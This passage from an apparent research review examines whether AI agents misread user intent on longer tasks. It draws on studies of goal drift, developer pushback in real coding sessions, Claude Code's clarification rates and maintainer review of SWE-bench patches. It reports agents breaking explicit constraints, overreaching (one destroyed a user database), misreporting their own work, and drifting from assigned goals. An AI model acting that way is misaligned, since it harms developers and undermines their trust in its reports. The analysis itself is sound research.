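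drift = max(0, φ_b − φₑ)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. A second score measures failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

All four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted over 30 steps when the prompt just stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and to ignore the other.

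Length mattered more when the agents had to switch goals. Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then return to emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking.

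Distance from the instruction explains little of this. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behaviour, similar to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. But the evidence is weak, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade and gets a high drift score however it understands its goal.

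Newer models resist the pressure far better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost none of the original drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others. But many did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already gone astray. After GPT-4o-mini had run a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks, which violated the prompt's requirement to use the whole budget.

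Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini didn't fully follow the goal when the prompt left out that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but it did so consistently once that detail was added. A drift score doesn't show whether a model misread an unclear instruction or disregarded a clear one.

Similar problems appear in more ordinary work. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists accumulated context as one of three likely reasons coding agents break constraints, along with outside pressure and the agents' own values. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. The agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, even though the information was still in their context.

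### When wishes change or emerge late

The shards in Laban's experiment only add to the request, so they don't test how models respond when a user changes their mind. Menon and colleagues came closer by giving agents a profit goal for 15 steps and then editing the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned on. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit.

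However, no message announced the change, whereas a person who changes their mind usually says so. The agents had a long record of their own profit-seeking, and some may not have noticed that the prompt now gave a different goal.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, a more realistic test in which users add to or revise their requests while an agent is working through a long web task. The first request and the interruptions are together equivalent to one original request, and leaving out any interruption changes the correct answer. Researchers can therefore compare an interrupted run with one in which the agent had the full request from the start. If the agent succeeds only in the uninterrupted run, it is able to do the task, and the log of the interrupted run may show whether it misunderstood the revision or understood it but failed to undo its earlier work.

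A longer history can also help an agent work out what someone wants. *π-Bench* (2026) follows five simulated users through 20 sessions each, with preferences that they don't state at first, such as how to name files. Earlier sessions helped agents meet such preferences in later tasks. GPT-5.4 met or asked about 67.0% of the unstated preferences before the user had to state them, and satisfied 65.6% of the requirements for the finished work. The user eventually stated any preference the agent had missed, so missing information can't explain the unmet requirements.

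## What developers objected to in 20,574 real coding sessions

Most of those multi-turn experiments used simulated users. Tang and colleagues, whose study supplied the pagination example, instead examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions published by real developers. They searched for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done, and about 27% of the episodes they found involved misread intent. Misreadings were rarer per message in command-line sessions, which tend to be longer, than in code-editor sessions. This is weak evidence about length, because the two kinds of session differ in many other ways and the study doesn't compare short and long sessions of the same kind.

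### How the study found its episodes

The sessions cover 1,639 repositories and come from two sources. The first is logs from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding assistants, which some developers commit to public repositories. The second is SWE-chat, a research dataset from developers who installed Entire.io's logging tool, which links each session to the code the developer finally kept. The editor sessions are all from SpecStory, while the command-line sessions are from both sources.

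Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The agent may have failed to do what the developer said or to work out what the developer meant. Because the definition requires a visible objection, the researchers don't have to guess what a developer privately thought, but they also don't count mistakes that nobody mentions.

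GPT-5.4, a language model, analysed the sessions in three passes. It wrote up each apparent episode with supporting quotations, discarded those that the quotations didn't support, and labelled the rest by form, cause, consequence and resolution. The most common reason for discarding an episode (36% of discards) was that it claimed the agent had never carried out an action, when the action might have been missing from the log. Another 20% of discards claimed that the agent had misread the developer's intent, though the developer hadn't objected. After these discards, 16,118 episodes remained.

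Human reviewers put the precision of the extracted episodes at 93%. The model's labels matched those of experts 82% of the time on average, but only 72% of the time for causes. In 500 of the sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340. A looser version of the filter kept 74% of candidates instead of 56%, but 27 of 30 extra episodes that the researchers checked were false positives. The totals therefore look fairly reliable. The boundaries between categories are less reliable, since when the model labeled one aspect at a time, its agreement with its original labels for the form of the failure was only 0.75.

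### Misread intent and broken rules

An episode can have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
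| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Misread intent is far more prominent in these sessions than in the labelled benchmark runs, probably in part because real requests leave more unspecified. The two measures also capture different failures, since a developer is likely to object to a misreading but may say nothing about a small bug that takes seconds to fix by hand.

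In one episode, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the proportions to 4:3. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. Tang and colleagues label this as both a misreading and overreach, meaning that the agent did more than the developer asked. They report that about 15% of misreadings also involve overreach.

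The study traces 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified instruction. That is lower than its definitions would suggest, because the labelling instructions describe a misreading as a case where the request "left interpretive room", which is nearly the same thing as underspecification. The other 56% have a different cause or one that can't be determined from the log, and causes are among the least reliable labels in the study. The figure is better read as a sign that gaps in requests are a major source of misreadings than as a measure of how much the developer is to blame.

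Misread intent is also hard to separate from broken constraints. In the episode chosen to illustrate a broken constraint, an agent helping with passwordless login kept changing a cloud configuration in ways that recreated the user account database, and the developer lost user data. The write-up says that the constraint "should have been inferred once user data loss became visible". A constraint that the agent had to infer is part of the developer's intent, so this episode could also count as a misreading.

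### How much pushback there is depends on the definition

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured pushback differently and found much more of it. It analysed a later release with almost 18,000 sessions and over 229,000 user prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. In the first release, which had 6,000 sessions, the combined figure was 44%. Tang and colleagues found just 0.051 episodes per user turn in command-line sessions, or about one every twenty turns.

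Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. Tang and colleagues told their model to record only episodes that materially impeded the developer, and one episode can span several angry messages. The SWE-chat classifier judges every prompt separately and counts any correction, rejection or report of failure, including messages in which the developer supplies missing context or changes the requirements. In one session, a developer first asked to hide a command from a program's interface and later asked to remove it altogether. The agent had understood the first request, so a message like the second isn't evidence of misreading. The classifier also makes mistakes, and correctly separated pushback from other messages on only 79 of 100 test prompts.

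Pushback in SWE-chat therefore can't serve as a measure of misread intent, though misreadings clearly caused some of it. One developer asked the agent to update a README, the file that describes a project, and it began running installation commands. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Agents seldom ask questions that could prevent such mistakes. Claude Code stopped to request clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's own usage data.

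The rate of pushback barely depended on how much of the code the agent wrote. It was about 46% both when the developer wrote all the committed code and when the agent wrote more than 99% of it. The rate varied more with the type of work, reaching 74% for user interfaces, where much depends on taste.

### Editor sessions and command-line sessions

Tang and colleagues come closest to testing length when they compare editor sessions with command-line sessions. Developers tend to work closely with the agent and make small requests in an editor, but more often delegate a broad task at the command line. Command-line sessions are longer, with a median of 5 user turns compared with 3 in the editor, and a 95th percentile of 59 compared with 25.

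Command-line sessions, the longer kind, had 0.051 episodes per turn, compared with 0.132 in the editor. Misread intent made up a slightly smaller share of episodes at the command line, while constraint violations made up about half, up from about a third in the editor. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives 3.7 misreadings and 4.3 constraint violations per 100 turns in the editor, compared with 1.2 and 2.5 at the command line. Every form of failure in the table was rarer per turn at the command line, but the drop was smaller for constraint violations than for most others, which is why their share rose.

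Suppose that these rates apply equally to every turn in a session of each type, and that misreadings occur independently. The expected numbers are then:

| | Editor: median | Editor: 95th percentile | Command line: median | Command line: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 3 | 25 | 5 | 59 |
| Episodes of any kind | 0.40 | 3.30 | 0.26 | 3.01 |
| Misreadings | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
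| Constraint violations | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0.13 | 1.49 |
| Chance of at least one misreading | 11% | 62% | 6% | 52% |

Within each type, a long session has roughly eight to twelve times as many misreadings as a median one, purely because it has more turns. But a 59-turn command-line session would contain fewer misreadings than a 25-turn editor session. Misreading could therefore appear to grow with length if we looked only at long sessions, or to shrink if we compared the two types. The calculation can't show which is right because it assumes a constant rate per turn, which is what we would need to test.

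### Why the comparison doesn't isolate length

The two groups differ in agents, tasks and dates. Claude Code accounted for 85% of SWE-chat's first release, and the command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, when models were better. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only SpecStory sessions. The differences kept their direction, but some shrank. Constraint violations, for example, made up 44.75% of command-line episodes instead of 49.49%. The choice of dataset therefore can't fully explain the differences, but variation in agents or tasks still could.

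The requests may have differed too. Underspecified instructions caused 17.65% of episodes in the editor and 11.15% at the command line. Developers may write more detailed instructions for large tasks, which would reduce misreading even if task length by itself increased it.

The amount of work in a user turn also varies. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examined 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026, all from editors. The median turn triggered 4 tool calls, but one in ten triggered 21 or more. If a command-line turn typically covers more work than an editor turn, there are even fewer visible misreadings per unit of work than the per-turn rates suggest.

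Misreadings that developers never mention could account for this difference. A developer in an editor sees each change as it appears, while one who has delegated a whole feature may not notice for days that part of it is wrong. For the true rates per turn to be equal, the share of misreadings that command-line developers mention would have to be a third of the share that editor developers mention, for example 20% instead of 60%. Nobody has measured either share. The discarded candidates give a rough idea of how many misreadings may go unmentioned. If the filter kept 56% of candidates throughout, it dropped about 2,500 for lack of an objection and kept about 4,300. Many of the 2,500 may reflect only the model's assumption about what the developer should have wanted.

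SWE-chat lacks some of the worst sessions, those in which the developer gave up and threw everything away, because Entire.io's tool saves a session only when the developer commits code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions went unrecorded and each deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. Developers may be more likely to abandon a long task that has gone in the wrong direction than a short one, in which case the logs understate misreading most on long tasks, where it wastes the most work.

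Objections also depend on the number of turns, because a developer can't object until the second message. If one in ten follow-up messages contained an episode, two-turn sessions would have 0.05 episodes per turn and ten-turn sessions 0.09, even if the agent did equally well in both. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a keyword search found explicit corrections in 38.7% of sessions with several user turns, 19.4 times the rate in single-turn sessions. The longer sessions also involved ten times as many tool calls, but a session with only one message can hardly contain a complaint about the reply. This bias raises the rate in long sessions, so it can't explain why the command-line rate was lower.

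The timing of an objection shows when the developer noticed a mistake, which may be long after the agent made it. A complaint at turn 20 could concern a misreading at turn 2. Zhao and colleagues found hidden errors of this kind in benchmark runs.

### Fewer misreadings over time, but a steady share

The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, by a fitted 0.000264 per day, or about 0.12 over the whole period. Part of the fall is due to the growing number of command-line sessions, which have a lower rate. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would account for only 0.081, the difference between the two averages, so the rate probably fell within at least one type of session.

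Misread intent's share of all episodes also fell, which may be entirely due to the changing mix of editor and command-line sessions. The fitted trend in its share was slightly upward in both groups, though neither trend was statistically significant. Misread intent makes up 28.39% of editor episodes and 24.31% of command-line ones, so the overall share can fall as command-line episodes become more common. If they went from 10% to 60% of the total, the overall share would drop from 28.0% to 25.9% with no change within either group.

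Misreadings remained a steady share of a falling total, so there were fewer of them per turn. This is some evidence that agents have become better at reading requests, or that developers have become better at writing them. Constraint violations, however, rose significantly as a share of the total in both types. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards code that passes tests, while compliance with a developer's stated rules is harder to score.

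The decline may not have continued. Baumann and colleagues found that pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although their measure also counts pushback for many reasons other than misreading.

### An analysis that would relate misreading to length

Tang and colleagues examine which failures occur together, whether they recur in the next session and how they change over time, but they don't report misreadings by session length. Their public data includes every label and complete session-level metadata, which would allow at least a first attempt at that analysis. It omits quotations from repositories without permissive licences, so researchers would sometimes need the original logs to see where in a session an objection came.

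Plotting misreadings against total turns would be misleading, because corrections add turns. If every task needed three user turns and each misreading added two more, every session of more than three turns would contain a misreading, even if the tasks were identical.

One way around this is to have people or a model read only the developer's opening request and estimate how long a skilled developer would need for the task. The outcome would be whether the developer's second message objects to a misreading, so nothing later in the session could affect either measure. If objections are more common after requests for longer tasks, among sessions with the same agent, the same type of tool and a similar date, misreading probably does increase with task length. Sessions without a second message would need separate treatment, because the developer may have been satisfied or may have given up.

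A second analysis could cover later turns. For turn t of session i, the chance p of an objection to a new misreading could follow

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log(H) + c·t + d·log(w)

where H is the estimated human time for the opening request and w is the number of tool calls since the developer's last message, with further terms for the agent, the month and the type of session. A positive b would mean that longer tasks carry more risk at every turn, and a positive d that the agent misreads more when it works for longer without a check. A positive c would fit an agent that loses track of the developer's wishes as the conversation goes on, but troubled sessions also last longer, so the model would need to account for earlier episodes in the same session.

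After a session with any misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of misalignment, compared with 34% otherwise. Neighbouring sessions are therefore not independent, and some are probably parts of one long task. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 11,579 editor sessions, found that developers often specify what they want step by step. An analysis that treated every session as a separate task would miss the longest tasks.

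Later work shows how much such adjustments can matter. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned recorded sessions into tasks for new agents. The agents succeeded in 25.8% of attempts when the original developer had pushed back at least once and 36.6% when the developer had not, which suggests that objections mark harder work. But the tasks with pushback drew on a median of four user turns, compared with one for the others. Adjusting for the number of turns shrank the gap to 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 13.6 points lower to 13.5 points higher. Tasks with longer written descriptions were also harder to solve. Both results measure success, so neither shows how often an agent misread the request.

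Replaying a session with a different agent would remove another source of confusion, since the task and the developer's wishes would stay the same, but the developer's recorded messages may no longer fit what the new agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore uses a model to extract what the developer wanted, the standards for accepting the work and the circumstances that prompted each request, and then to simulate the developer's replies. *SWE-Together* (2026) also replays sessions. It scores agents by the number of corrections they need, counting each gentler nudge as a fifth of a correction.

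As a check, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with a simulated developer and two agents, one told to avoid the actions that had annoyed the real developer and the other told to repeat them. The first agent did better in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the simulated developer could partly distinguish them. But in about half of the replays, the simulated developer requested work that the real developer had never wanted. An agent that ignored such a request would appear to have misread the developer, even though the mistake was the simulator's.

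## Questions and interruptions in Claude Code as goals get more complex

Public session logs show where developers objected, but not where an agent avoided a misreading by asking first. Anthropic counted how often its coding agent, Claude Code, asked questions and how often users interrupted it in about 500,000 sessions. As goals became more complex, questions roughly doubled and interruptions rose slightly. Neither rate measures misreading. Many of the questions and interruptions had nothing to do with what the person wanted, and misreadings could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as questions doubled.

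### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks the user something, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model, Claude, to judge how complex each goal was and why each stop occurred. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check those judgments. In a parallel analysis of other companies' agents, the researchers give editing a line of code as an example of minimal complexity, and writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws unaided as examples of high complexity. Complexity is only loosely related to task length. A goal can be complex because the work is technically hard, even if the request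 is fully specified. If Claude rated goals after reading whole sessions, frequent stops may also have led it to overrate the complexity of some goals.

Claude asked questions "more than twice as often" on the most complex tasks as on minimal ones, while users interrupted complex tasks "only slightly more frequently", according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Anthropic shows the rates in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, gives the two figures for the most complex goals. Anthropic's descriptions imply that on the simplest goals, the question rate was less than half the figure for the most complex goals and the interruption rate was only slightly lower.

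| Share of turns | Simplest goals (implied) | Most complex goals (Cosmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude asked for clarification | below 8.2% | 16.4% |
| User interrupted | slightly below 7.1% | 7.1% |

The margin of error is under one percentage point at every level, so chance can't explain the rise in questions. But if a turn on a complex goal involved four times as many actions, twice as many questions per turn would mean half as many per action.

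### Which stops concerned intent

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. Anthropic lists the most common reasons, which cover 92% of Claude's stops and 68% of the interruptions. The last column below is an interpretation of those labels.

| Reason | Share | Does it concern intent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude stopped to:** | | |
| offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes |
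| get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | No |
| clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| ask for credentials or access | 12% | No |
| get approval before acting | 11% | Sometimes |
| **The user interrupted because:** | | |
| Claude lacked technical context or needed correcting | 32% | Sometimes |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Rarely |
| the user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | No |
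| the user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No |
| the requirements had changed | 5% | Yes, but Claude had not misread them |

Between 13% and 59% of Claude's stops therefore concerned intent, not counting stops for unlisted reasons. The range is wide because a choice between approaches could be about what the person wants (page links or infinite scroll) or about a technical matter the person has no view on. The largest group of interruptions also mixes intent with other causes, since it includes users who supply a missing fact about the code and users who say "that's not what I asked for."

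If the 13% also held for the most complex goals, Claude would have asked about a vague request in only about 2% of turns. That may explain the 3% that Baumann and colleagues found in public logs, if they left out most requests for credentials, test results and approval.

### Three reasons Claude might ask more

Complex goals may simply leave more details unspecified. Anthropic gives the example of a request to submit receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude turns out to lack information about the cap and any other rules that apply. Like many of the gaps in HiL-Bench, this one becomes apparent only during the work.

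Claude may also be better at noticing gaps when the work is complex, perhaps because it plans more carefully. Or it may find more choices to offer, including some the person doesn't care about. The three explanations have very different implications for misreading, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes at most one gap and one question per turn.

| Invented numbers | Turns with a gap | Gaps Claude asks about | Turns with an unneeded question | Turns with any question | Turns where Claude guesses |
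|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple goals | 16% | half | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Complex goals, more gaps | 32% | half | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Complex goals, better detection | 16% | all | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Complex goals, more choices offered | 16% | half | 8% | 16% | 8% |

The number of questions doubles in all three cases, but the number of guesses that can turn into misreadings doubles in one, falls to zero in another and stays the same in the third. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know how many gaps there were and which questions addressed one. HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 score uses this information for gaps that were planted deliberately.

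Anthropic leans towards detection as the explanation. It trains Claude on ambiguous situations, rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming, and presents the doubling as a sign that this training works. The doubling can't show that without the same figures for a model that lacked the training. The February study is more cautious. It says the pattern suggests "some calibration", but notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features may affect the rate. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude presents its whole plan for approval before starting. If people use it mainly for big tasks, it could raise the number of questions by itself.

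Other evidence suggests that detection was far from complete. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models ambiguous programming tasks and compares the number of questions they ask with the number the task requires. Nearly all asked too few. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the period of Anthropic's study, had one of the larger shortfalls, and letting it reason before answering made the shortfall slightly larger.

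Some evidence also supports the third explanation. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice, and such offers don't have to be about intent. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project to speed up low-level code for graphics chips, in which Claude Code asked the developer 35 structured questions. Of these, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop. An agent that asks whether it may stop already understands that the developer wants faster code.

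Anthropic's table of reasons pools every level of complexity, so it can't show whether questions about vague requests become more frequent as goals get more complex. The table could look the same if those questions stayed at a constant rate per turn and offers of choices accounted for the whole rise. Anthropic has the data to split the reasons by complexity, which would help. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions, and describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. A study of that kind would be one way to get the breakdown.

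### Why interruptions say little about misreading

Users interrupt only when they notice something and decide it can't wait, so the interruption rate depends on how people supervise as well as on what the agent does. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. This difference is larger than the slight one between simple and complex goals, and Claude is unlikely to misread experienced users nearly twice as often.

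Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to a change in how they supervise. Beginners tend to approve each action in advance, so they can prevent a mistake without interrupting. Experienced users more often let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong. Fully automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would by itself raise their interruption rate.

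People don't necessarily watch complex work more closely, though. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on minimal-complexity tasks but only 67% on high-complexity ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. If Claude Code users also check a smaller share of the work on complex goals, misreadings of those goals could double without causing more interruptions.

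Many users who notice a misreading never interrupt. Half of all turns end within 45 seconds, so it is natural to object in the next message instead. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections are more common than interruptions, but they are not included in Anthropic's interruption rate. Longer turns also give people more time to interrupt, so if turns on complex goals run longer, interruptions could rise slightly per turn while falling per minute.

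### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's own staff

From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes would follow if Claude had become better at understanding what employees wanted, but also if it had only become a better programmer, since employees would then have fewer bugs to point out.

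The two figures may not describe the same sessions. Claude sorted sessions into four levels of complexity, and the success rate covers only the hardest level. Anthropic reports the intervention figure as an average per session and doesn't mention a level. It also doesn't say what the success rate was before it doubled, so most of the hardest tasks could still be failing, as they would be if the rate had risen from 10% to 20%.

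Employees may also have intervened less because they had less time to check the agent's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck on what agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The paper describes the company in 2026, so it shows only that this explanation is plausible for late 2025. Inattention could also have made the agent look more successful than it was, because Claude judged success too and may have taken a session without complaints for one that went well.

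### Who decides, and what expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Misreading intent is mostly a planning error, so Claude had the most room to pursue the wrong task in the 30% of planning decisions it made.

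Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. It therefore worked longest without a check in the sessions where it also decided most about the goal. Misreading could plausibly grow with length in this way, but Anthropic compares who made the decisions with the number of actions, not with success.

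The 70% may also overstate how much of the plan came from the user. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a version of Claude Code that favoured one of two options, assigned at random with equal probability. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored the agent's preference. An accepted suggestion like this appears in the transcript as the user's decision, even if the user had no such wish beforehand.

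Success rose with the user's expertise at the particular task, which Claude rated on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The study's strictest measure, verified success, requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work and similar estimated value.

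Each message from an expert also led to more actions, about 12 compared with 5 for novices. Longer turns were therefore associated with more success across users, whereas we would expect less success if long unsupervised stretches were the main cause of failure. However, the users and their tasks differed. After controlling for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

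Clearer requests could explain part of the experts' advantage. Claude rated users' expertise partly on how precisely they framed their directions, and precise directions are also harder to misread. But the rating also reflects what users ask Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as verified success. Experts are probably also better at spotting broken code, which would help them even if Claude understood every user equally well.

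## Code that passes tests but is not what maintainers wanted

Anthropic's measure of verified success counts passing tests as hard evidence, and many coding benchmarks rely on tests alone. But tests can be too lenient or too strict to reflect what the person wanted. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tests in the same benchmark also reject correct solutions for lacking details that the task never mentioned. Neither study shows whether these errors become more common on longer tasks.

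### Four maintainers and 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues, or reported problems, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. A program then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some are tests that the old code fails and a correct fix should pass, and others check whether the agent's change has broken anything else.

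METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx, and one of the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five models had written for 95 of the issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed provided a small check on whether the tests reject good work.

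The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their main code. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once wanted those changes. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the patch's author misread the request, because reviewers differ in taste and a project's standards may have changed since the original merge.

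METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points, which implies that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing patches.

METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the review was also harsher than real life, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The single attempt is a serious limitation for a study of intent, because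 newcomers often learn what maintainers want from review comments. The results don't distinguish an agent that would have fixed everything after one comment from an agent that never could.

### Misreadings, unstated standards and plain errors

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason. The last column below is an interpretation.

| Maintainer's reason | What it covers | Likely cause |
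|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Misread intent or plain error |
| Breaks other code | The patch causes failures elsewhere | Plain error |
| Code quality | Wordy code, or code that departs from the project's standards | Mostly unstated standards |
| Other | No documented reason | Unknown |

Misread intent has no category of its own. Most of it probably falls under core functionality, along with ordinary bugs that the tests didn't catch. Suppose someone reports a crash on one input, and the agent's patch handles only that input. The reviewer would give the patch the same label whether the agent thought that person cared only about that input or failed to find the underlying fault.

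Code quality is further from misreading as defined here, because an agent that fixes the right bug in an unwelcome style has still pursued the right task. If the project's written guidelines prohibit that style and the agent was told to follow them, this is a constraint violation. Often, though, the standard exists only as a pattern in the surrounding code that a careful newcomer would pick up by reading. This resembles the gaps that an agent can fill by looking around, except that the agent may not realise there is anything to look for.

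The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it also had more that passed the tests but failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, about as many as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code quality was substantially worse. Agents with nearly equal test scores can therefore differ considerably in how well they meet a project's expectations.

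The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the gap there may be larger because that reviewer was strict.

### The gap and the human time a task takes

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of decisions, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each task takes a person.

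| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons look like evidence that maintainers object more as tasks get longer, but a constant rate of objection could produce the same drop. Take METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a horizon of 50 minutes by tests. If maintainers reject 42% of passing patches at every length, the chance of acceptance on a t-minute task is

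P(accepted) = 0.58 / (1 + t/50)

which reaches 50% at 8 minutes. That matches Sonnet 4.5's result without any effect of length on the maintainers' decisions, and 42% is close to the average rejection rate across the five models after METR's adjustment.

It would be useful to compare the share of passing patches that maintainers accept on five-minute tasks, half-hour tasks and so on. METR has the decisions and time estimates to do this, but it doesn't report that breakdown. The range of lengths is also narrow. The human-written patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and METR warns that some of its horizons depend on extrapolating beyond the data. An earlier METR comparison used much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and METR's own staff reviewed the changes, so METR doesn't consider the two strictly comparable.

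It is also unclear whether the gap is widening as models improve. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### Tests that demand what nobody asked for

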